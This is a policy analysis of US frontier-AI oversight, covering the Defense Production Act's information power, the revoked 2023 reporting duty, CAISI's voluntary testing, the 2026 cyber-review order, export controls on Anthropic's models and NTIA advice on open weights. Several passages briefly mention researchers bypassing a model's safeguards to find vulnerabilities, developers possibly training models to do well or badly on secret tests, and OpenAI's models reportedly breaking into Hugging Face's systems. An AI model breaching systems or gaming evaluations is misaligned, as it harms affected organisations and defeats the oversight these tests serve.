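Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes the three parts, or titles, that remain. Title I lets the President make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Title III lets him pay companies to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including section 705, which lets him demand information from industry.

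The 2023 reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Critics argued that the order had little to do with the Act's purpose, because the government was not using it to buy anything from AI developers or to direct what they produced.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act currently allows the President to obtain information from any person, and to require reports and record-keeping, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." He must consider the information necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

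Those studies are the industrial surveys that BIS has run for years, such as the 2010 assessment of counterfeit electronics. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what is holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in the defence industry.

Before officials use the power, they must define the scope and purpose of their inquiry and confirm that no responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition was easy to meet for AI because many developers had stopped publishing the details needed to calculate their training compute.

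Anyone who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train such a model, and far below the European maximum. But the government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that defied the order could be punished for contempt.

The section's confidentiality rule covers information that the President deems confidential or that the supplier asks the government to keep confidential. An official who wilfully discloses this information faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

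### The argument that the order went too far

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) concedes that the broad language of section 705 would give a president significant discretion, but argues that the words about enforcing or administering the Act limit it. On her reading, the Act exists to keep critical goods and services available for national defence, so any reports the President demands must serve that purpose.

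Mehra supports this with the Act's history. Presidents have used it to prioritise military contracts, speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline and obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each case the country needed something tangible that might have been in short supply. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra notes that the market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order. She also criticises presidents of both parties for uses of the Act unrelated to AI, citing President Trump's use of it to keep meat-processing plants open and President Biden's use of it for baby formula.

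Mehra also objects that the order addressed speculative future dangers, whereas earlier presidents had used the Act for active crises or foreseeable emergencies. The government was not trying to buy, stockpile or finance anything, and she thinks the information would mainly have helped officials design future regulation. The draft BIS rule was also open to objection because it would have replaced a single survey with open-ended quarterly notices.

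She expected courts to be sceptical. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court required a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, judges also hesitate to find that Congress has delegated a power of great economic or political significance unless it did so clearly.

Members of Congress have had a similar dispute over energy. The Congressional Research Service reports that some opposed the Biden administration's use of Title III to expand production of clean energy technologies. As with AI, the question was how broadly a president can interpret national defence.

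### The argument for a broad reading

The Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" extends well beyond weapons. It includes homeland security, energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Defense Production Act defines critical infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems. A model that could help someone break into a power grid's control systems would be relevant to protecting that infrastructure, and one that made biological weapons easier to build would be relevant to homeland security.

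Congress widened the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" by adding energy in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003. Levin (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told a House committee that this also widened the purposes for which presidents may use the Act.

Presidents of both parties have read the Act broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration used it in October 2026 to provide $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that the Act has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. The legal scholar Dan Farber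 is less surprised, writing in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026) that the Act, as a wartime law, seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed government control. Presidents' broad readings of the Act do not prove that a court would agree with them.

The text of section 705 is better evidence. It does not require an emergency, and its sentence on industry studies does not require the government to be buying anything. Its references to reports and record-keeping fit a continuing duty at least as well as a single questionnaire.

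A bill now before Congress, H.R. 7688, would allow the President to use Title I only in a declared emergency or disaster, but it would not add that condition to the information power. The bill cannot settle what earlier Congresses meant, but its drafters evidently saw no need to require an emergency before the government may collect information.

Mehra also describes the order's purpose too broadly. The aims she criticises, such as preventing discrimination and labelling AI-generated content, come from the order's general statements of policy. The reporting section had the narrower purpose of ensuring that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available, including for national defence and critical infrastructure. Its interim questions about test results all concerned dangerous capabilities.

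### How a challenge might have gone

No court decided whether the order exceeded the president's authority under the Act. If one had, it would probably have upheld most of the reporting duty.

The January 2024 survey was the easiest part to defend because it closely resembled the industry studies that Congress had expressly approved. The duty to report large computing clusters was also defensible, since the location and size of the country's computing capacity are ordinary facts about its industrial base. Even Mehra thought courts would probably defer to an order that required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. Reports on how developers protected their weights from theft are close to that kind of disclosure.

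The quarterly notices were somewhat more open to legal challenge, because the government would have had to show why it needed information on a permanent basis. BIS could have cited its argument about the needs of defence manufacturers. The weakest provision was the draft rule's catch-all request for other safety and reliability information. A judge could have asked how officials had defined the scope of such an open-ended inquiry, and struck out the request while leaving the rest of the rule in place.

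The whole scheme would have been hard to overturn under the major questions doctrine. BIS estimated that the reports would take a handful of large companies a modest amount of staff time. The order did not require companies to delay anything, though Mehra, who gives no cost estimate, argues that compliance could delay products and put American companies at a disadvantage. Her argument about political significance is stronger, since states considered nearly 700 AI bills in 2024. She also acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations and not to executive orders. A final BIS rule would have been an agency regulation, so it would have been easier to challenge if it had taken effect.

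### The two orders of January 2025

Mehra's brief, published in January 2025, recommended narrowing Executive Order 14110 to foreign threats and concrete defence needs. On 20 January, the day he returned to office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked the whole order along with many other Biden-era orders.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change section 705, which only Congress can repeal. It also did not necessarily excuse past violations. Under the Act's next section, liability for offences committed while an order under the Act was in force continues after the order ends, so prosecutors could in theory still have charged a company that had wilfully ignored the 2024 survey.

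Revoking the Biden order did not automatically cancel all of the many steps agencies had taken under it. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed on 23 January, directed three presidential advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the Biden order and identify any that might hinder a new policy of sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and to grant any available exemptions until they could do so.

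The new order mentions neither the BIS draft nor the information companies had already supplied. A quarterly reporting duty for AI developers was an obvious candidate for the review, but the order left the decision to officials.

### The draft rule and the collected reports

BIS does not appear to have finalized its proposed rule or formally withdrawn it. A proposed rule does not bind anyone, so developers have not had to send the quarterly notices. The 10^26 threshold has had no legal effect on them since the order ended.

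The Commerce Department has apparently not said whether it kept, shared or destroyed the answers to the 2024 survey, and Executive Order 14179 did not direct it to do any of these. Developers' answers did not become public when the duty ended, because the confidentiality rule is in section 705, not in the revoked order.

Much of the information would have lost its value quickly anyway. Officials can learn very little about the models of late 2026 from an early 2024 report on planned training runs and unfinished models. The government lost the prospect of regular updates, which would have let it compare a company's plans with what the company later built.

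### The Act's own expiry date

The Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress has reauthorised it at least 53 times since 1950, usually before it expired, but most of its provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended the Act to 30 January 2026, and later to 30 September 2026 through the annual defence policy law.

A stopgap spending law then extended the Act again. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry date to 11 December 2026, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the stopgap became law on 2 September. As of early December, the Act will therefore expire within days unless Congress extends it again. Rosenberg's *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (2026) reports that lawmakers were discussing another stopgap in late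 November. That stopgap would need a separate clause to extend the Act.

H.R. 7688 would provide a longer extension, to 30 September 2031. It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to supply information from $10,000 to $100,000 and stop the President from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August.

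These lapses would have created problems for the AI reports even if the Biden order had survived. Under the draft rule, companies would have owed a quarterly notice on 15 October 2025, when the Act had lapsed. BIS could have pointed out that section 705 gives the President the power to obtain information for two years after the Act ends. A company could have replied that the Congressional Research Service does not list section 705 among the provisions exempt from the expiry date. The government would have had a reasonable argument, but it would also have faced a new legal dispute over whether a notice was due.

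### How easily each duty can change

The European duty is part of a regulation adopted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The duty has no expiry date.

| Change | European duty | US duty of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the duty | Parliament and the Council must pass new legislation, proposed by the Commission | The President could revoke it alone |
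| Changing the compute threshold | The Commission can adopt a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | The Secretary of Commerce could set new technical conditions |
| Letting the legal basis expire | Not possible without new legislation | Possible whenever Congress failed to renew the Act |

The European procedure is slower, but it does not guarantee that the duty will last. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, and the EU adopted it in July 2026. The Omnibus kept the notification duty but delayed the main rules for high-risk systems, which shows that European legislators can retreat from parts of the Act fairly quickly when enough of them agree.

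A delegated act could also greatly reduce the number of notices without changing the duty. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as the Joint Research Centre study recommended, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP training run in the earlier example would no longer trigger a notice automatically. Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, and either could extend that period by another three. The Commission may legally change the threshold only to reflect the state of the art, but it has more freedom over enforcement. It could weaken the duty without any formal change by rarely pursuing late or missing notices.

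The American duty was easy to end partly because the Biden administration had not finished turning it into a regulation. To repeal a final rule, BIS would normally have had to publish a proposal and consider comments, which would have taken months. Legislation would have lasted longer still, which supports the Center for AI Policy's advice that Congress explicitly authorise the reports.

A president can end the reporting duty without Congress, and a future president could restore it the same way as long as the Defense Production Act remains in force, probably starting with a survey like the one BIS sent in January 2024. Companies would then have to rebuild reporting procedures that the next election might make unnecessary again.

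## The voluntary access that replaced the US duty

The revocation of the Biden order in January 2025 ended the compulsory reports, but the government kept another way to learn about unreleased models. In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it early access to their models. The agreements outlasted the order, and the White House chose a similar approach when it returned to the subject in June 2026.

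### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to its major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so the government had no legal means to obtain a model that a company withheld. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they also did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

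The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and later renegotiated the two agreements to match its own AI policy. CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

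Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model can do even where the public version might refuse a dangerous request. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Under the 2023 duty, officials had to rely on the developer's own account of its test results.

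### Why the White House returned to the subject

The new agreements came 15 months after the president revoked the Biden order, as the White House was considering closer oversight of the most powerful models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change to models that find cybersecurity flaws extremely quickly and precisely, above all Anthropic's Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had decided no existing safeguards were sufficient for Mythos and let only a handful of organisations use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates a later version, Mythos 5, as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

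A draft order in May would have given the government access to such models for 90 days. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it a few hours beforehand. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, writes that phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly led to the cancellation. The loudest objection was that the draft would slow American developers in their race with China. Others feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime in practice.

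Twelve days later, on 2 June, the president signed Executive Order 14409, which reduced the period to 30 days. Accounts differ on how much else changed from the draft. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90 days of testing as mandatory, while Tillipman treats the draft as voluntary and says that the clause disclaiming a licensing requirement survived "intact". If the draft already contained that clause, the main concession was the shorter period. This was a large concession, since Anthropic released a public model of the same class as Mythos less than three months after restricting Mythos.

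### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the new arrangement. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, were to lead the work. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had only a consulting role.

Officials first had to build the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Before deciding whether a model exceeds that threshold, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how they reached a result.

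The voluntary framework gives a developer three options. The developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give officials access to it. The developer can also work with officials to select the trusted partners that will receive the model early. The order does not say that taking one of these steps commits a developer to the others.

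Only the developer's participation is voluntary. As Tillipman points out, the White House order does not require a developer's request for a designation, so the NSA director could designate a model whose developer had never approached the government. The order attaches no penalty or duty to a designation, but it also gives the developer no procedure for contesting one and states that it creates no enforceable rights. By contrast, a European provider that disputes its model's classification can submit evidence and must receive a reasoned decision.

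Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, applies to developing new models as well as releasing them, so agencies also could not rely on section 3 to require a company to get permission before training a model.

Tillipman objects to the choice of the NSA because CAISI already had working relationships, testing experience and public agreements. She cites a Wall Street Journal report that, a week after the order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessment reports while agencies implemented the order, although testing continued internally. She proposes that CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside testers, and that the NSA supply secret details about threats in a confidential annex.

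The NSA's expertise in cyberattacks and access to classified intelligence about them are good reasons to involve it. The test questions also have to stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to do well or badly on them. But these reasons do not explain why the general standard must be secret too. Officials could publish the kinds of ability that count, such as attacking a well-defended network without human help, and keep the individual tests classified.

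### When the 30 days begin

Under the order, the 30 days of government access come before the planned release to trusted partners, which can happen well before the public release. News reports often leave out this distinction and describe the scheme as government access for 30 days before release.

Suppose a company plans to give its model to selected infrastructure operators on 1 October and to the public on 1 December.

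| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Government access can begin |
| 1 October | Trusted partners receive the model |
| 1 November | Government access would begin if the 30 days ran back from the public release |
| 1 December | Public release |

Government testers could have the model 91 days before the public does. If the period were counted back from the public release, they would receive the model a month after the partners, too late to advise on whether the partners should have it.

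The order doesn't specify how long the partner stage should last, and it doesn't cover a company that skips this stage and launches publicly. Such a company could reasonably count back from the launch, since that would be the first time anyone outside the government received the model.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials access for three days would still be within the order's terms. Nothing requires the developer to wait for the results. If testers found a serious problem on the last day, they would have to persuade the company to delay the release. The Congressional Research Service lists possible gaps in the scheme, including reviews too short to identify the risks, developers that decline to take part, and a threshold that is too narrow.

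Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one developer, which it does not name, tried a staged release before the framework existed. On 26 June, the company announced that it had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" and expected broader availability within weeks.

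### The framework completed in August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials presented the framework to a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia, but did not intend to publish it. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework, but the official told Axios that information being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

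What the public knows therefore comes mainly from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, which reports these terms:

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that presents national security risks.
- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
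- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that the policy excludes open models, citing three people familiar with it.

The reported definition does not quite match the order. The order refers only to cyber capabilities, whereas "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. The order also makes no exception for open models. The two texts could be consistent if the NSA's cyber threshold determines what counts as a national security risk, but Axios found that the framework does not clearly define that phrase or "state-of-the-art".

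Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows what users will receive, including its safeguards, while results from an early version can soon be out of date. But a company that learns of a serious flaw a few weeks before launch has little time to fix it and may already have promised customers a release date.

Another reported term is that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff. Such a limit would seriously burden a company that uses its newest model to write code, but it would also reduce the risk from internal use of models before release. The phrase could equally refer to government employees, which would better fit the rules on secure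 storage and access logs.

It is also unclear whether the companies have committed themselves. Nolan writes that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the White House announced no agreements afterwards. OpenAI had said in June it would give the government early access to its covered models, and Anthropic has promised early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security.

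By September, even the companies involved were relying on their memory of the final text, because officials had not let them scan or photograph it. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), dated 9 September, reports that they still did not know how to start the process, who would review a model or exactly which models counted. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one. The text also contained no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face breach. A White House official said work with industry on implementation was continuing.

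Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a concern within the industry that companies officials have not briefed on the secret framework may stay out of the voluntary scheme because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes the advantage held by large developers that have seen the terms and can prepare for them. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

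In August, officials told companies that they would hold a public event about the framework later that month. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. It also has not disclosed who the trusted partners are or how many models the government has reviewed under the framework.

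### How it compares with the 2023 duty

Unlike the 2023 reporting duty, the 2026 order gives officials access to the model itself, but it gives them much less information about what companies are planning.

| | 2023 duty | 2026 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above a published figure, or ownership of a very large cluster | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |
| Timing | From the planning of a training run onwards | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
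| Content | Reports on training, weights, security and test results | Access to the model |
| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and others | Cyberattacks, under the order's text |
| Legal force | Compulsory, with penalties for wilful refusal | Voluntary |

A company could work out from its own plans whether the 2023 duty would apply, but it can't do this for the new trigger, which is a classified capability threshold. The new trigger is better targeted, though. The NSA could designate a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into networks even if it was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 2023 compute threshold.

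Direct access gives officials better evidence about a finished model, because they can run tests that the developer never ran. But access to one model doesn't reveal anything about the next training run, where large computing clusters are or who holds a company's weights. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results, so officials may recover some of this information informally. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

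The order's narrow focus on cyber risk matters less as long as CAISI's agreements continue, because they cover national security risks more broadly. An official worried about biological weapons could ask CAISI to test a model for that risk. Such testing depends on five companies staying in agreements they can probably leave, and on CAISI having enough staff and money. Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations.

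For a brief period in 2024, the government had both compulsory reports and voluntary access, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. The reports could show officials which models were coming, and the access let them check what those models could do. The June order strengthens voluntary access but does not restore compulsory reporting.

### The export controls and the dispute over "voluntary"

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality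 in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws. The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, so outsiders could not compare this account with the government's reasoning. Mayer Brown considers the models' reported offensive abilities a factual basis for the department's finding of risk. On 26 June the department exempted certain partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique.

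The department's authority came from export-control law, mainly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not from Order 14409. The Commerce Department often uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter was also legally doubtful, because BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

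Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Early access therefore did not protect the company from a restriction three days after release, and the order contains no such protection for developers that use the new framework.

Critics cite this kind of pressure when they argue that the scheme is voluntary only in name. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime" in remarks quoted by Nolan, and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Tillipman expects the pressure to come from government purchasing, since an agency could first favour suppliers that take part and later require participation, much as a federal security review for cloud services became a practical condition of selling to the government. The administration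 says the framework is voluntary. The order expressly disclaims a licensing requirement and presents the policy as collaboration with industry, and officials say they are consulting many more companies than the three that commented on the draft. Anthropic objected to the June action but supports a power to block unsafe releases if it comes from a transparent statutory process. The administration is right about the order's text, since a developer can decline without breaking any rule. The critics' concern about incentives is reasonable for companies that sell to the government and saw what happened in June, though no company appears to have been penalised for declining to take part.

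## The NTIA's advice to monitor open weights and not restrict them

The White House left open models out of its August 2026 framework, which fits the NTIA's advice from two years earlier. Executive Order 14110 had dealt with open weights separately from the reporting duty. Its Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult companies, academics and civil society about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, then report to the President on their risks and benefits and recommend a policy.

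The NTIA, which advises the President on telecommunications and internet policy, did this work for the Secretary. It requested public comment in February 2024, received 332 replies and held two public events. It drew the findings in its July 2024 report largely from this feedback, so the report mainly reviews arguments and existing research.

### Marginal risk

The NTIA did not ask whether open models can do harm, since closed models and search engines can too. It asked about marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond closed models and other existing technology. A risk had to pass three comparisons before it counted as a reason to restrict future releases:

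- **With closed models:** it must be greater when the weights are public than when the developer keeps them.
- **With other tools:** it must be greater than the risk from search engines, ordinary software and smaller AI models.
- **With open models already released:** a future model must add something to what people can already download, because a restriction can't recall those models.

The NTIA applied the same comparisons to benefits. Its treatment of cyberattacks shows how the test works.

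Open weights make some attacks easier, because the developer cannot enforce its safeguards or watch for misuse. But OpenAI told the NTIA that it had disrupted state-affiliated groups using ChatGPT for cyber operations, which suggests that some attackers choose a closed model even when open ones are available.

Hackers could already download free attack software such as Metasploit, and such tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, which weakened the case for restricting open weights. The NTIA thought the largest near-term increase in risk might come from phishing and other ways of deceiving people.

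The NTIA noted that Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details. Restricting future models would not have removed the attackers' access to Llama 2. Open models also help defenders, who can adapt one to detect threats without sending confidential data to another company. The NTIA concluded that the marginal cyber risk was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help than the internet.

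The test works less well when models improve in small steps. If each new open model adds only a little to the last one, no single release may seem worth restricting, even though the total increase over two years is large. The NTIA partly anticipated this problem by warning that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

### The three options

The NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness.

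Restriction could have meant a ban on publishing some weights, export controls, a licence before release, or a staged release in which access widens as the developer learns about the risks. It might have kept models trained on biological data away from people trying to make weapons, and made it harder for rival countries to build on American work. But it would have hindered outside safety research and could have driven developers abroad. The risk would have remained if other countries kept publishing comparable weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

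Promoting openness would have helped small businesses and academic researchers, who can rarely afford to train a large model. It would also have left the government less prepared for a dangerous model.

The NTIA chose monitoring because the evidence did not establish either that restrictions were justified or that they would never be justified. An immediate ban would also have made it harder to gather that evidence, since researchers learn about open models by using them. Monitoring had drawbacks too, including government spending and disclosures that companies might find intrusive.

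### How the monitoring was meant to work

In the NTIA's *Recommendations*, the programme has three steps: collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it.

The NTIA wanted the evidence to include audits and tests of closed models as well as open ones, because what a leading closed model can do today is a good guide to what open models will do later. It wanted the government to encourage such audits and to require them where it had the authority. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, with public results where possible. Agencies would do their own research and pay for outside studies.

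Officials would then keep a portfolio of possible risks, including unlikely ones. Each entry would contain one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and policy responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to operate other systems, or social, such as how many people use a model or how easily someone can buy the materials for a weapon.

The NTIA accepted training compute and parameter counts as a first filter but did not want to rely on them. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was too small for the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, yet it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters. The agency therefore listed ten factors to consider, including the quality and confidentiality of the training data, the number of people affected and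 the model's results on particular tasks.

Crossing a threshold would not trigger a restriction automatically. Officials would consider acting if the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. They could then choose from a range of measures:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ban on public distribution | Nobody outside the developer's control gets the weights or online access |
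| Hosted access only | The public can use the model online but can't download it |
| Structured access | Selected users, such as vetted researchers, get the weights |
| Duty on hosting platforms | Sites must remove restricted weights or limit who can download them |
| Measures away from the model | Examples are controls on dangerous materials and better phishing filters |

The NTIA suggested that the government might limit access under existing export-control law or ask Congress for new powers, but it did not examine the legal authority in detail. It expected that the most effective measures would often target something other than the model itself. It also said that the effectiveness of limits on weights depends heavily on other countries adopting similar ones.

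### The information and staff it needed

The programme depended on developers sharing information about unreleased models. Without that information, officials would learn of a new capability only when a company announced it, after part of the warning period had passed. The 2023 reporting duty could have given officials training plans and test results, but less than six months after the NTIA's report, President Trump revoked the order that imposed it, though the voluntary testing agreements remained.

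The government also still had to build the monitoring programme that the NTIA recommended in 2024. The NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks from foundation models. It called for more technical staff, as well as social scientists and lawyers. An engineer can measure whether a model finds software flaws, for example, but somebody else has to judge whether hospitals could repair their systems in time.

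### Too late, or a step towards restriction

The NTIA conceded that, without better research and monitoring, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the dangerous model's weights. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can.

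Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that openness helps defenders too. His company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. He says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. But Hugging Face is an AI company with expert staff, so its success is weak evidence about what a small hospital could do with the same model.

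To deal with the timing problem, the NTIA relied on the "policymaking runway", the lead that closed models have over open ones. This works only if closed models reach a capability first and the government can respond before open models catch up.

Supporters of open models, by contrast, worry that once officials have a list of risks, thresholds and prepared restrictions, they may find it easier to restrict a model than to justify leaving it alone. The NTIA deliberately kept restriction as an option. It also said that access limits should require significant evidence and that officials should count the benefits of open models when setting thresholds. Published thresholds could protect developers, because officials who wanted to restrict a model would have to show that it had crossed one.

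### From monitoring to promotion

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved closer to promoting open models. It said that they help start-ups, researchers and organisations that can't send sensitive data to an outside company, and that American open models could become a global standard. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers. The plan gave the NTIA a new task, which was to bring companies and other groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. It also called on CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for censorship.

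Some officials privately wanted restrictions on Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. This would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

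The debate resumed in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, but continued to defend open models in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that senior officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, but set the idea aside for now after Silicon Valley objected.

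These discussions give some support to the fear of later restriction, though they did not come from the NTIA's programme. The administration based its public case on intellectual property and competition with China, and no official appears to have cited a marginal-risk threshold. The industry is still worried. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to preserve this access, citing benefits such as lower costs.

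### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI has done more than any other American agency to carry out the NTIA's first two steps. It began with DeepSeek in September 2025 and found that the Chinese company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by NIST, credited the Action Plan and said the results showed that "American AI dominates". That November, CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the next spring. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes it as the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed by then.

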